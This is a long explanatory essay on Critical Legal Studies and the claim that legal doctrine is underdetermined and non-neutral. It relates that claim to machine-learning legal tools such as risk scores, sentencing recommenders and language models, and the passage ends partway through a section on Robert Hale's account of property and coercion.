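# Critical Legal Studies, the claim that law is not neutral, and automated legal systems

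## What Critical Legal Studies was, and which legal tasks are now automated

Critical Legal Studies (CLS) was a movement of American law professors, active from 1977 until about 1990, who held that legal reasoning is political and helps to sustain hierarchy. Most were on the political left, and their main target was the belief that judges decide cases by a neutral method, separate from politics. Their claim is now also relevant to software that developers build from records of past cases. Courts and law firms use such software to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, suggest a sentence, forecast how a lawsuit will end or draft legal text. If past decisions reflect the inequalities of the society in which judges made them, the software may reproduce those inequalities. How far it does so depends on which parts of the critics' argument were right.

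### Doctrine, formalism and the realist attack

Legal doctrine is the body of rules, concepts and precedents that judges cite as reasons for their decisions. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court follows, or at least has to address, in a similar case. The judge usually sets out the reasons in a written opinion, which lawyers read to work out what rule the case stands for. Suppose a customer slips on a wet shop floor. Under legal doctrine, shopkeepers owe their customers reasonable care, and an earlier court may have found that a shopkeeper who left a spill for an hour broke that rule. If the new spill was there for fifteen minutes, the judge has to explain in the opinion whether the two cases are similar enough for the precedent to apply.

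Judicial opinions matter more in the United States than in most countries. Duncan Kennedy, a leader of CLS, described the usual contrast with continental Europe in *The Paradox of American Critical Legalism* (1997). In theory, a continental judge interprets a legal code for the case at hand, and the next judge may read the same code the opposite way. Kennedy thought scholars had shown this contrast to be exaggerated, and he noted that the English, who also have judge-made law, neither rely on judges nor dissect their opinions as Americans do. He argued instead that the reasons were political. American judges have decided high-stakes questions with little legal tradition to draw on, and their politics have shifted back and forth. Each side has therefore had good reason to discredit the reasoning of the other side's judges, and American law schools teach students how to do it.

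Formalism is the view that legal materials alone dictate the result of a case, or the habit of judging as if they did. In *The Critical Legal Studies Movement*, Unger (2015) argues that nineteenth-century jurists believed a free society has its own built-in legal form, which scholars could find in the law of contract and property. On this account, they took contract and property rights to be a neutral framework and regarded laws that redistributed wealth as politics. Unger considers it a caricature to picture them, as people often do, deducing every answer from a complete system of rules.

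Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court, made an early attack on formalism. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), he advised lawyers to look at law as a bad man would, caring only about what the courts are likely to do to him. On this view, law is a set of predictions about courts. In 1905 the Supreme Court relied on freedom of contract to strike down a New York law limiting bakers to sixty hours a week. Holmes wrote in dissent that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases". The general principle of freedom of contract could not settle whether sixty hours was a reasonable limit for a baker.

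Felix Cohen, a lawyer and philosopher, made the point more precisely in "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935). New York's highest court had once asked whether a Pennsylvania coal company was "in" New York, because a plaintiff could sue it there only if it was. Cohen replied that nobody can observe where a corporation is. He argued that the judges had to decide whether it was fair to make the company defend itself in New York, which was a question about costs and burdens. The word "in" hid the fact that they were making a choice. Cohen was one of the legal realists, American scholars of the 1920s and 1930s who argued that formal rules alone do not explain judges' decisions.

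After the Second World War, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks at Harvard led the "legal process" school, whose members accepted much of what the realists had said but thought judges could still stay out of politics by following neutral principles and keeping to their proper role. Unger calls the resulting method "reasoned elaboration", in which the interpreter reads each law in light of the best purposes and principles that could lie behind it. He objects that legislation comes out of fights and compromises between rival interests, so the interpreter must invent much of the coherent purpose. The legal process school was the orthodoxy when the founders of CLS were students and young teachers.

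### From Madison to the law-and-political-economy movement

In a podcast interview, the Systemic Justice Project's *Ep 2* (2022), David Trubek, who helped found the movement, traced its origins to Yale Law School between 1969 and 1973. Trubek was a junior teacher there, and Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet were students. Kennedy was among the most visible student radicals. The protests frightened the senior faculty, most of the junior teachers involved were not promoted, and the group scattered. Trubek and Tushnet went to Wisconsin and Kennedy to Harvard, where Roberto Unger, a Brazilian legal and social theorist, was also working. Trubek and Kennedy drew on this network for the first Conference on Critical Legal Studies, held in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1977. In *The Utopian Beginning*, Gabel (2020), a guest at the conference, recalled that the invitation letter mentioned the sociologist Max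 Weber and "even more radical writers" but avoided naming Marx.

Harvard's undated overview, *Critical Legal Studies Movement*, describes how the civil rights struggle and the Vietnam War persuaded the founders that American law favoured the rich and powerful, which did not fit the story of impartial judges. Yet activists and their lawyers had also used law to win real change, which did not fit the Marxist story of law as a mere by-product of economic interests. Tushnet's *Critical Legal Studies* adds that the founders took legal realism to have more radical implications than many of the first realists had seen. To explain how law could favour the powerful and still help activists, the founders argued that doctrine can support more than one result in a case, but that the results tend to favour groups that already hold power, while legal language makes the outcome look fair.

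Trubek had hoped for an alliance with the law-and-society movement, whose members used social science to study how law works in practice. It failed almost at once. The Wisconsin social scientists saw the newcomers as radicals acting out, and the newcomers thought that surveys and statistics only reproduced the existing order. Trubek told the Systemic Justice Project that one CLS professor from Harvard had said to a law-and-society scholar, "We just don't think you're worth our time." The breach did lasting damage, because the claim that courts predictably favour the powerful is a claim about how often they do so, and CLS writers mostly supported it with history and close reading, seldom with counts of cases.

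Members of the movement disagreed about how law and power are connected. Morton Horwitz, a Harvard legal historian, treated law as a tool. His *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) argued that judges in the early republic knowingly rewrote private law to help commerce, for example by removing older checks on unfair contracts. Once merchants and industrialists had what they wanted, the book claimed, judges turned to formalism, which made the new rules look timeless. Kennedy argued instead, in a 1975 manuscript, that law has "a measure of autonomy" from economic interests, and set out to map the patterns of thought that lawyers of one period share. He found conflicts in them that no argument could resolve, such as the one between individualism and altruism in contract law. Mark Kelman, of Stanford, found something similar in criminal law, where doctrine avoids the question of whether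 people act freely or as their circumstances determine.

The legal historian Robert Gordon took this argument furthest in "Critical Legal Histories" (1984). Gordon reasoned that if law rests on contradictory ideas, no economic system can require any particular legal rule. Schlegel replies in *CLS Wasn't Killed by a Question* (2007) that a rule can serve a group without being necessary to it. Schlegel's example is the US Securities Act of 1933, which made companies register new share issues and give buyers a prospectus. Hardly anyone reads a prospectus, but over time the Act drove the most dubious issues out of the national market, which probably raised the standing of the large eastern firms. A rule that dealers must hold a lot of capital would likely have done the same. The example is persuasive, and it removes the need to choose between the two camps, because law can regularly work to someone's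 advantage even where the lawmakers had other ends in mind and other rules would have done as well.

Unger had tried to combine both positions in 1983, arguing that existing institutions powerfully shape what people do, but that no law of history determines which institutions a society must have. Moyn (2024), in *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies*, considers this the movement's best idea. He faults Horwitz for tying law too rigidly to economic interests and Gordon for underestimating how much of social life is constrained. Moyn prefers the term "underdeterminacy", the view that legal materials rule out some results but leave several open. He finds that few members of CLS ever believed the stronger thesis that a judge can justify any result.

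The last annual conferences took place in the early 1990s, and participants disagree about why the movement declined. Gabel blames the Reagan years. Hiring and tenure committees turned against members of the movement, and Paul Carrington, the dean of Duke's law school, wrote that professors who did not believe in law ought to leave the academy. Schlegel thinks that CLS mainly ran out of new ideas. When he confided this worry to Trubek in the late 1980s, Trubek replied, "Quiet Schlegel. Someone might hear you." But Schlegel also mentions elitism and the tenure troubles of younger members, and the two explanations are hard to separate because young scholars are the people most likely to renew a school of thought.

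CLS also had internal conflicts. Feminist members organised their own CLS conference in 1985. *Ronald Reagan, the Modern Right, and…the Rise of the Fem-Crits* (Baumgardner, 2019) presents the conference as part of a wider effort to build feminist scholarship inside the movement. In *Cycles of Critique*, Goodrich describes a panel in Washington in the early 1990s at which Tushnet said that CLS had grown out of left-wing intellectuals' feeling that they had no place in the law schools. Kimberlé Crenshaw, a founder of critical race theory, replied that she had no interest in whether middle-class white men felt they had a place.

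Interest in CLS has returned through the law-and-political-economy movement, a network of mostly progressive scholars who study how law creates markets and distributes what they produce. Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and Sabeel Rahman set out its programme in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020, and it now has groups at many law schools. Some members think CLS focused too much on judges' arguments and was too vague about the economy, a complaint Munger and Seron made when they asked why the Conference had refused to help develop a theory of political economy. Moyn urges these scholars to keep what was sound in CLS, so his essay is advocacy as well as history. The version he wants to revive is easier to defend than the one opponents attacked in the 1980s.

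### How a program learns from past cases

Some legal software, such as a tax calculator, follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other programs use machine learning, which derives rules from examples. Each example pairs inputs with a label, the recorded outcome that the program learns to predict. For a program that forecasts rearrest, one example might contain a past defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, with the label 1 if police arrested that person again within two years and 0 if not.

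The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, or weights. A very simple one first computes

s = w₀ + w₁ × (earlier arrests) + w₂ × (age)

and then turns s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer compares p with the label across the examples, shifts each weight a little in the direction that brings the two closer, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the model on cases that they kept out of the training.

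Suppose training ends with these invented weights, w₀ = 0.5, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.04. A defendant aged 25 with three earlier arrests gets s = 0.1, a probability of about 52 per cent. One aged 50 with no arrests gets s = −1.5, or about 18 per cent. The negative weight on age came from the training examples, not from a rule someone wrote that young people are riskier. Modern systems have billions of weights and far more complicated formulas, but everything from a simple decision tree to GPT-4 depends on statistical patterns in its training data, as McBride explains in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*.

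Four kinds of legal tool work in this way. They differ in what goes in, what comes out and, above all, in the label.

| Tool | Input | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Age, criminal record and other facts about a defendant | A number estimating the chance of rearrest or of missing court | Later arrests or missed court dates of past defendants |
| Sentencing recommender | The offence, its circumstances and the defendant's record | A sentence or a range of sentences | Sentences that judges gave in earlier cases |
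| Search and prediction tools | A question or document; for prediction, the details of a dispute | A ranked list of cases; the likely result | Relevance of documents to past searches; results of past cases |
| Language model | Text, such as a question or a bundle of documents | Text, such as an answer, a contract or a draft judgment | The next word in existing text; later, ratings of the model's answers |

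American judges see risk scores when they decide on bail or a sentence, and parole boards see them when they decide whom to release. Many scores are checklists in which each fact about the defendant adds or subtracts points, but the statisticians who set the points usually worked from the same sort of records and labels. To a judge, sentencing recommenders look much like risk scores, because they also take in a criminal record and return a number.

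Researchers have tried to predict judgments for about half a century. McBride notes that Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to do so in 1974. In the 1990s, others applied neural networks (models with layers of weights) to construction disputes. Few companies sell outright predictions, although Lex Machina has helped lawyers forecast litigation since 2010. Search tools have done much better commercially. A lawyer can type a question in ordinary English, or upload a whole brief, and the program returns cases that match it in meaning even if they share none of its words.

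Language models, which train on large amounts of text to produce text, reached lawyers quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By McBride's count, at least fourteen legal technology companies had announced products that used OpenAI's GPT models by February 2023. One of these products, Casetext's CoCounsel, answered research questions with a memo and summarised contracts. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Developers then train it further on judgments of which answers are good. McBride denies that the result is legal reasoning, even if it looks like a lawyer's work. Models have become far more capable since, and what to call their work is a separate question from what they learned from.

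A risk score and a sentencing recommender may use nearly identical inputs, but they are trained on different outcomes. The risk score is trained on people's later conduct, or more exactly on the conduct that police and courts recorded, and its developers can check its predictions two years later. The recommender is trained on past judgments. Its accuracy is its agreement with earlier judges, and no later event can show that a sentence of four years should have been three. A program that predicts who will win a lawsuit is in the same position. A language model is trained on judicial opinions along with statutes, textbooks and much else, so it is much harder to say whose judgments its answers reflect.

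When a program learns from past judgments, the kind of bias in those judgments matters. Bias in application means that judges treat like cases differently for a reason the law does not allow, as when a judge gives a Black defendant a longer sentence than a white defendant with the same offence and record because of race. Bias in the law itself means that a rule or category favours one group even when judges apply it correctly. In 1986, for example, Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. Most of the people federal courts then convicted of crack offences were Black, and judges who followed the statute exactly still sent them to prison for far longer than people convicted over the same amount of powder. A program that treats like cases alike can reduce bias in application, but one that followed the law perfectly would preserve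 all the bias in the law itself.

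## How the same legal materials can support opposite results

The indeterminacy thesis is the CLS claim that legal doctrine can support more than one result. In its strong version, the thesis is that doctrine can support any result in every case. Practising lawyers know most of the observations behind the thesis, and several came from the legal realists, so the dispute is mainly about how much those observations prove.

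### How a result comes to be open

Lawmakers can frame a command as a rule or as a standard. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) examines this choice. A rule attaches a legal result to facts that anyone can check, such as "a person under 21 cannot make a binding contract". A standard sets a goal, such as fairness, due care or good faith, and leaves the judge to decide whether the facts meet it. If the age rule is meant to protect people too immature to choose freely, it will shut out some mature twenty-year-olds and leave some immature adults unprotected. A judge who assessed each person's maturity could avoid both errors, but could also act on a personal dislike, and nobody would know in advance which contracts would hold.

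Standards leave results open by design. Kennedy argued that many rules are just as open because they are really standards. American courts traditionally cancel a contract if both sides were mistaken about the "substance" of what they were trading, but not if they were mistaken about a mere "quality" of it. In *Sherwood v. Walker*, a Michigan case of 1887, a breeder sold a cow cheaply because both sides thought she was barren, but she turned out to be pregnant. The court sided with the seller, holding that a barren cow is a different thing from a breeding cow. It could as easily have called fertility a quality and enforced the sale. On Kennedy's account, a judge in such a case decides what is fair and then presents that decision as a classification of the mistake.

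Other rules have a counterrule that applies to almost the same facts. Suppose a builder demands an extra $5,000 halfway through a job and the customer agrees. The promise does not bind the customer, because the builder already owed the work and gave nothing new in exchange, which lawyers call a lack of consideration. But if the judge finds that the two cancelled their old contract and made a new one at the higher price, the promise does bind. The same conversation can fit either description, so a judge who thinks the builder took advantage of the customer can use the rule, and a judge who thinks the increase was fair can use the counterrule. Kennedy added that rules tend to loosen over time, because judges are tempted to make exceptions when a result is harsh, and each exception makes it seem more unjust to apply the rule strictly in the next case.

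Precedents are flexible in a similar way. A later judge can read the decision about the hour-old spill narrowly, as a ruling about hour-long delays, or broadly, as requiring shops to clear up any spill their staff have had time to notice. A fifteen-minute-old spill falls outside the narrow reading and probably inside the broad one. Felix Cohen claimed in 1931 that judges always face such a choice, because several rules fit all the past decisions but give conflicting answers in the new case.

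Lawyers' general arguments about how to read a text also tend to come in opposed pairs. In 1950 the realist Karl Llewellyn listed twenty-eight pairs of canons, the maxims that courts cite when they interpret statutes, and called one side of each pair the "thrust" and the other the "parry." Under one canon, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under its parry, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. Justice Antonin Scalia later objected that most of the parries only show that a canon has limits. This is a fair point against some of the pairs, but a judge still has to decide where the limit falls.

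Policy arguments can also support opposite results. Kennedy's best example concerns changing moral views. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, had argued that because attitudes to unmarried mothers were shifting, officials should judge each woman's case individually rather than by a fixed rule. Philip Heymann and Sara Holtz, writing about the treatment of severely disabled newborns, argued that shifting moral views made fixed rules essential. In commercial law, theorists since Max Weber had thought that merchants, more than anyone, need strict rules, yet the drafters of the American code on sales of goods chose standards such as "reasonableness" because they thought merchants would find them more predictable than the old technicalities.

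Kennedy saw two moral outlooks behind such arguments. Individualists think people should look after their own interests and owe others little beyond what they have agreed to or what clear rules demand. Altruists think people owe one another some sharing and sacrifice even where nobody promised it. He argued that individualists lean towards strict rules and altruists towards flexible standards, and that most people are drawn to both outlooks. In his view, no neutral calculation of human wants could settle the conflict, because the two outlooks rest on different ideas of what a society is for.

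If accepted legal arguments support both results, they cannot explain why a judge chose one. The choice must depend on something else, such as a sense of fairness, a political outlook or the habits of the profession.

### A mistaken bid, decided twice

Two contract cases show how the same legal materials can support opposite results. A general contractor bidding on a public contract collects prices from subcontractors and suppliers and submits one total. If a supplier mistakenly quotes too low and withdraws the quote after the contractor has bid, one of them has to bear the loss.

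The Second Circuit's *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros., Inc.* (1933) concerned linoleum for a public building in Pennsylvania. An employee of Gimbel, a New York merchant, underestimated the amount needed by about half. Gimbel then wrote to twenty or thirty contractors, offering to supply all the linoleum at a stated price if the winning bidder accepted promptly after the award. Baird used that price in its bid. Gimbel discovered the error the same day and telegraphed a withdrawal, which reached Baird after it had bid but before the state had awarded the contract. Baird won the contract, tried to accept the original offer and sued when Gimbel refused to honour it.

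Judge Learned Hand ruled for Gimbel. Under the ordinary rule, a person can withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. Baird argued that it had accepted by using the price, but Hand pointed to Gimbel's letter, which asked for acceptance after the award. Baird also relied on section 90 of the *Restatement of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law published by the American Law Institute in 1932. Under section 90, a promise on which someone has reasonably and substantially relied is binding, even without consideration, "if injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". Hand held that the section did not apply because Gimbel had proposed an exchange, linoleum for a promise to pay, and had made only an offer until Baird gave that promise. He added that Baird could have insisted on a contract before using the figures, and that courts should not strain to help people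 "who do not protect themselves".

Twenty-five years later, Traynor (1958), in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, decided a very similar dispute the other way for the California Supreme Court. On 28 July 1955, William Drennan was preparing a bid for a school, due that evening, and his secretary was taking subcontractors' prices by telephone. Star Paving offered the lowest paving price, $7,131.60. Drennan used it in a total bid of $317,385, backed by a ten per cent bond, and won. The next morning, Star Paving told him that the price was a mistake and refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After several months of looking, Drennan hired another firm for $10,948.60. The trial court awarded him the difference, $3,817.

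Traynor agreed that there was no ordinary contract, since Drennan had not accepted the offer before Star Paving withdrew it. But the telephone bid had not mentioned withdrawal, and Traynor treated this silence as a gap for the court to fill. When someone offers a reward for doing a job and another person starts it, the law implies a side promise not to withdraw the offer halfway through. Traynor found a similar side promise in Star Paving's bid. Drennan had given nothing in exchange for that promise, but Traynor used section 90 to treat his reliance as a substitute for consideration. Star Paving had wanted Drennan to rely on its price, because it would get the paving work if he won the main contract. Drennan also had no reason to suspect a mistake, since paving bids in that area commonly varied by 160 per cent. Traynor concluded that Star Paving should bear the loss because it had caused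 the error.

Hand treated a commercial offer as not yet a promise, so there was nothing for section 90 to enforce. Traynor wrote that the offer "constituted a promise", so section 90 applied almost automatically. Both arguments were respectable legal reasoning, and they fall on the two sides that Kennedy described. Hand applied a clear rule and expected businesses to look after themselves, while Traynor applied a standard of reasonable reliance and asked what was fair between the parties. Traynor cited Hand's opinion once, with a "cf." at the end of a string of cases, and did not discuss it.

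A careful lawyer could try to reconcile the two decisions. Gimbel's letter described how to accept, whereas Star Paving's bid did not. Baird also heard of the withdrawal before it had won the contract, while Drennan had already won. Neither court had to follow the other, either. The two decisions therefore don't prove that a single judge could have reached either result, but they do show that two able judges, working from the same section of the *Restatement*, could give complete and competent reasons for opposite results on nearly the same facts. In both cases, though, the law left only the choice of whether the supplier or the contractor would pay for the mistake. Nobody suggested that a third party should.

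### Openness in the concepts or in the lawyer's work

In *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis*, Rasulov separates two ways that CLS writers explained this openness. On the conceptualist reading, indeterminacy is an objective feature of certain concepts. Words such as "property", "consent" or "duress" have so many valid interpretations that a rule built on them cannot solve the problem it was made for. Tushnet argued this about rights. People may all believe in autonomy, but nobody can derive a particular result from it without assuming social arrangements that another believer might reject. More precise drafting would not help, because the drafters would also have to assume some arrangements.

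On the phenomenological reading, which Rasulov traces to Kennedy and Peter Gabel, indeterminacy lies in the experience of the person using the legal materials. A clause that seems clear to a layperson may look ambiguous to a trained lawyer, and an activist may see possibilities that a detached academic misses. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, Kennedy (1986) imagined himself as a judge whose first view of "the law" conflicted with "how-I-want-to-come-out". In Hogan's (2015) retelling, the judge sits in Boston and must decide whether to forbid striking union bus drivers from lying down in front of buses driven by non-union drivers. The judge starts with a rule that protesting workers may not interfere with the owner's means of production, and at first this rule feels like a constraint.

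A judge who sympathises with the strikers can then look for ways to weaken the rule. The judge might find that earlier courts tolerated brief obstruction, that the precedents all involved damage to property, or that the protest counts as speech. After some hours the rule may look much weaker or as solid as before, and the judge cannot know which without trying. On this account the rule does constrain the judge, but how much depends partly on skill, time and motive. Almeida Ribeiro (2024), writing as vice-president of Portugal's Constitutional Court, reports a similar mixture of freedom and constraint in *A Constitutional Judge at Work*. Introspection by a few judges and professors is thin evidence about judges in general, but it fits how advocates work.

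Rasulov combines the two readings by treating certainty and uncertainty as products of group effort over time. Groups of lawyers, such as consumer advocates, defence lawyers or economists, write briefs, judgments and articles that make a rule seem more open or more settled. The harder and longer they fight over it, the less settled it becomes, and people fight hardest where the stakes are high. The law of mistaken bids changed in this way, becoming more settled. The California Supreme Court later restated *Drennan* as a general rule that a subcontractor impliedly promises to keep its bid open for a reasonable time after the award. The second *Restatement* of 1981 adopted much the same approach, and most American law students now learn Traynor's answer. A contractor's lawyer troubled by Hand's opinion in 1940 would now have an easy argument.

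This account explains change well, but it is weaker at explaining why some rules are rarely disputed. Rasulov answers that nobody has cared enough to contest them, which has some merit. Henry Clay entered the US Senate in 1806 at the age of 29, although the Constitution sets a minimum of 30, and no senator objected. But his case shows only that officials can ignore a clear rule, since anyone who had objected would have had a far better argument than Clay.

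### Easy cases, right answers and the critics of the thesis

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, offered a middle position before CLS existed. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. If a by-law bans vehicles from a park, a family car falls in the core. The by-law leaves open whether a bicycle or a toy car is banned, so a judge who decides that question is making a choice. Hart thought that people who deny that rules ever bind are often disappointed absolutists, who gave up on rules after finding that they don't settle every case.

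Lon Fuller had already attacked the idea of a fixed core in 1958. He imagined veterans mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet few people would think the ban was meant for it. Kennedy later objected that Hart treated the recognition of core cases as automatic, although a judge who works at a case can sometimes move it out of the core. These replies show that the border can shift, but not that the core is empty, because the ban clearly stops a family from driving its car across the grass for a picnic.

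Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, developed this point into a sustained attack on the strong thesis. He began with two sets of results in a given case. Set A contains every order a judge could possibly issue, however absurd, and set L contains the orders a judge could reconcile with the whole body of law.

| State of the law in the case | Definition | What the judge may do |
|---|---|---|
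| Determinate | L contains exactly one result | Reach that result |
| Underdeterminate | L is smaller than A but contains several results | Choose within limits |
| Indeterminate | L is the same as A | Anything at all |

Solum needed only one case outside the bottom row to refute the strong thesis, and he offered many. For example, the opening paragraph of his article did not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and a homeowner who eats ice cream at home breaks no law. A defender of the thesis might add facts until some rule applied, such as that the ice cream was stolen. Solum replied that having to invent facts shows that the law was clear about the original ones.

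Solum then argued that proofs of indeterminacy usually prove something weaker. Girardeau Spann had suggested that the real principle behind the rule that a US president must be at least 35 might be maturity, so that a court could admit a precocious candidate of 34. Solum accepted this for the sake of argument but pointed out that an immature eleven-year-old would still be excluded, so Spann had loosened the constraint without removing it. Even in the hardest cases, Solum wrote, the court gives judgment for one of the parties and not for a stranger. In *Drennan*, likewise, L contained only a judgment for the contractor and a judgment for the paving company, with some room over the amount.

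Some critics fell back on a philosophical argument. Tushnet drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that any conduct can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation. On this view, one could insist that a blue Mercedes is not a "motor vehicle" on Tuesdays. Solum accepted that nothing in the words excludes this, since words get their meaning from shared practice. But no driver or judge has any reason to act on the possibility, so it cannot show that courts are free in any way that matters.

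Tushnet also tried a narrower claim, that a skilled lawyer can reach any result in any "interesting" case. Easy cases cannot refute this claim, but Solum answered that it risks being circular. The US Supreme Court selects many of its cases because lower courts disagree about them, so it is no surprise that they are hard. If "interesting" means that a lawyer thinks the case worth bringing, the claim is false, since lawyers bring plenty of cases they are certain to win. He suggested that law professors may overrate indeterminacy because they teach from casebooks full of disputed appeals, while most potential disputes never reach a lawyer.

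Solum's most damaging argument was that the critics' position conflicted with their own aims. They wanted to show that legal doctrine conceals and sustains inequality, and many wanted to use doctrine for reform. But if doctrine has no influence on results, better doctrine cannot improve them, and it is hard to see what harm existing doctrine does in court. James Boyle, a CLS writer himself, had noticed the same tension.

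Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection. He thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer, because the law includes principles as well as rules. His favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that a judge in a hard case should look for the interpretation that best fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. Principles can compete without contradicting each other. On this view, self-reliance and the protection of people who rely on others are both principles of contract law, and either Hand or Traynor gave them the wrong weight.

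There may well be a right answer in that sense, and judges do argue as if there were one. But finding it requires a moral judgment about which principles matter more, and Kennedy's individualist and altruist would make that judgment differently. Each would believe the other had misread the law. Dworkin's theory describes what judges should look for, but it gives an outside observer no way to check whether they have found it.

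Ken Kress argued in "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989) that law is at most moderately indeterminate, and that moderate indeterminacy does little to undermine the authority of courts. Someone has to settle a dispute that the law leaves open, and a fair procedure for doing so may be all that citizens can ask. If a statute allows two to four years in prison, a judge who chooses three has not usurped anyone's power. This argument seems right when everyone knows that the judge is choosing, but it is much less persuasive when the judge presents a choice as something the law required, which is what the critics complained about most.

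### Predictable results without legal compulsion

The most practical objection is that lawyers predict results all the time, which they could not do if any result were possible in every case. Clients pay them for advice on whether to sue or settle. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1921 that nine times out of ten "right-minded men" would have acted no differently had they known the judge's ruling in advance.

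Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, answered that a decision can be predictable without being legally compelled. Total rainfall in the United States varies little from year to year, so this year's total is a good guide to next year's but does not cause it. Past decisions may likewise be a good guide to future ones because the same judges, or similar people, will make them. Although the Supreme Court officially outranks every other American court, Yablon would forecast a federal trial judge's decision by looking first at that judge's recent decisions, then at the court of appeals above, then at other trial judges whom the judge probably knew, and perhaps only then at the Supreme Court. Cardozo's figure of nine in ten was an impression rather than a count, and he credited the agreement to the instincts of right-minded people, not to rules.

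The result of a case can therefore be predictable even when the legal materials support both sides. Yablon cites an argument by Joseph Singer, a property scholar, that the Fourteenth Amendment requires socialism. A lawyer can build this argument from accepted legal materials, but any lawyer can predict that no American court will adopt it. In Singer's view, people can predict results if they know the context, including the customs of the community, the role of the court and the politics of the judge.

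Solum thought this too easy. Judges report that rules constrain them, and the simplest explanation is that they read the rules and try to follow them. Anyone who proposes a different cause has to describe how it works, and the critics had mostly just named possible causes. Clare Dalton, who wrote about contract law, saw another problem. If the same contradictions run through all of modern culture, then shared culture should be as unstable as doctrine and cannot explain why judges agree.

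The American abortion cases show both causes at work. In 2018, Mississippi banned most abortions after fifteen weeks, which plainly conflicted with *Roe v. Wade* and the decisions that followed it. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2019. One of its judges, James Ho, voted for that result while making clear that he thought the precedents were wrong, which is hard to explain by politics alone. Only the Supreme Court could overrule those precedents, and in 2022 it overruled *Roe* and upheld the Mississippi law. The text of the Constitution had not changed, but three new justices had joined the Court since 2017, and all three voted to overrule. Many observers had predicted the result based on who the justices were.

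The case also shows that "rules" and "shared conventions" overlap. Ho followed *Roe* because American judges share a convention that lower courts obey higher ones, and without some convention of that kind no rule would have any force. It is more useful to distinguish regularities that judges could openly defend as reasons from those they could not. A judge can justify a ruling by writing that a higher court has settled the question, but not by writing that the claimant was poor or that landlords seem more trustworthy than tenants, even if such attitudes make the results equally easy to predict.

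Software that learns from past outcomes can predict a court's decisions without showing that the law required them. Suppose landlords win nine in ten eviction cases before a certain court. The tenants may have had no defence under the lease, or the judges may have rarely listened to their defences. A program trained only on who won would learn the same pattern either way and forecast the next case equally well. Its accuracy is evidence that the court is consistent, but it does not show which explanation is right.

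### The version that survives

Easy cases are enough to defeat the strong thesis, and the record mostly supports Moyn's view that few members of the movement held it. Solum quotes sweeping statements by Dalton and Spann, but he also calls Kennedy's 1976 article "very cautious". He lists Yablon among defenders of the strong version, but Yablon's main claim was that doctrine never fully explains a result. Solum also quotes Kennedy's later position that judges do apply rules but that rule application is "never something that has to happen".

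In his restatement, Moyn accepts that there are easy cases and that lawmakers can make law more determinate, at least on simple matters. He still claims that underdeterminacy is "prevalent", or common in disputed cases. Solum came to a similar conclusion. He thought that doctrine underdetermines the results in many actual cases, and that only careful study of cases could settle how many. Neither writer supplies such a count, so "prevalent" remains a judgment, and it applies more safely to contested appeals than to routine trial court cases.

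Moyn adds that the range of available arguments is a social fact. He borrows a distinction from Jack Balkin, a former student of Kennedy's, between legal arguments that are "on the wall" at a given time, meaning that respectable lawyers will take them seriously, and those that are "off the wall". Arguments rarely move from one group to the other, so judges leave most of their theoretical freedom unused. Moyn thinks that a theory of law should explain why, and he notes that nobody has yet developed one that does.

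Underdeterminacy by itself does not show that law favours anyone. If judges decided the open cases by tossing a coin, mistaken suppliers and careless contractors would each win half the time, as would landlords and tenants. The claim that results favour people who already hold power, which the CLS writer Wythe Holt called "tilt", needs separate evidence about the content of the rules and which side judges choose.

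## How rules that look neutral can favour some groups

Prejudiced judges could explain part of why the law favours people who already hold power, but the critics were more interested in how a fair-minded judge could add to this advantage by applying an ordinary rule. They looked at the rights that judges take as a starting point, the categories judges use to define a legal wrong, and how legal language makes the outcome seem fair.

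### The property rules behind a free bargain

A baseline is the starting distribution of rights or outcomes that people treat as natural, so they expect only departures from it to be justified. In the 1905 case about bakers' hours, the majority's baseline was whatever a baker and an employer had agreed. A sixty-hour limit on the working week therefore seemed to be state interference, and an eighty-hour week a private matter.

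In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Robert Hale (1923) argued that the state coerces people and affects how income is distributed. He was answering a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to enforce contracts, prevent violence and fraud, and leave most other economic matters alone. Carver thought that when the government protects property, it only stops other people from using force against the owner. Hale replied that this misdescribes the law, which also forbids people from picking apples in someone else's orchard even if they use no force against anybody.

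Hale then traced what this means for a worker who owns nothing. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids eating any particular food without its owner's consent, and owners rarely give food away. Growing food requires farmland, and in a settled country somebody owns every piece of it. Making goods to sell requires machinery, which also has owners. The remaining way to get money is to take a job on some employer's terms, so Hale concluded that the law "coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

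Employers face pressure too, because workers can quit and customers can refuse to buy. An employer would give even powerless workers enough to keep them working, just as an owner feeds a horse. Hale argued that anything workers get beyond that minimum comes either from the employer's sense of obligation or from the fear that the workers will leave. Each person's income therefore depends on how much pressure that person can exert and resist, which property law largely determines.

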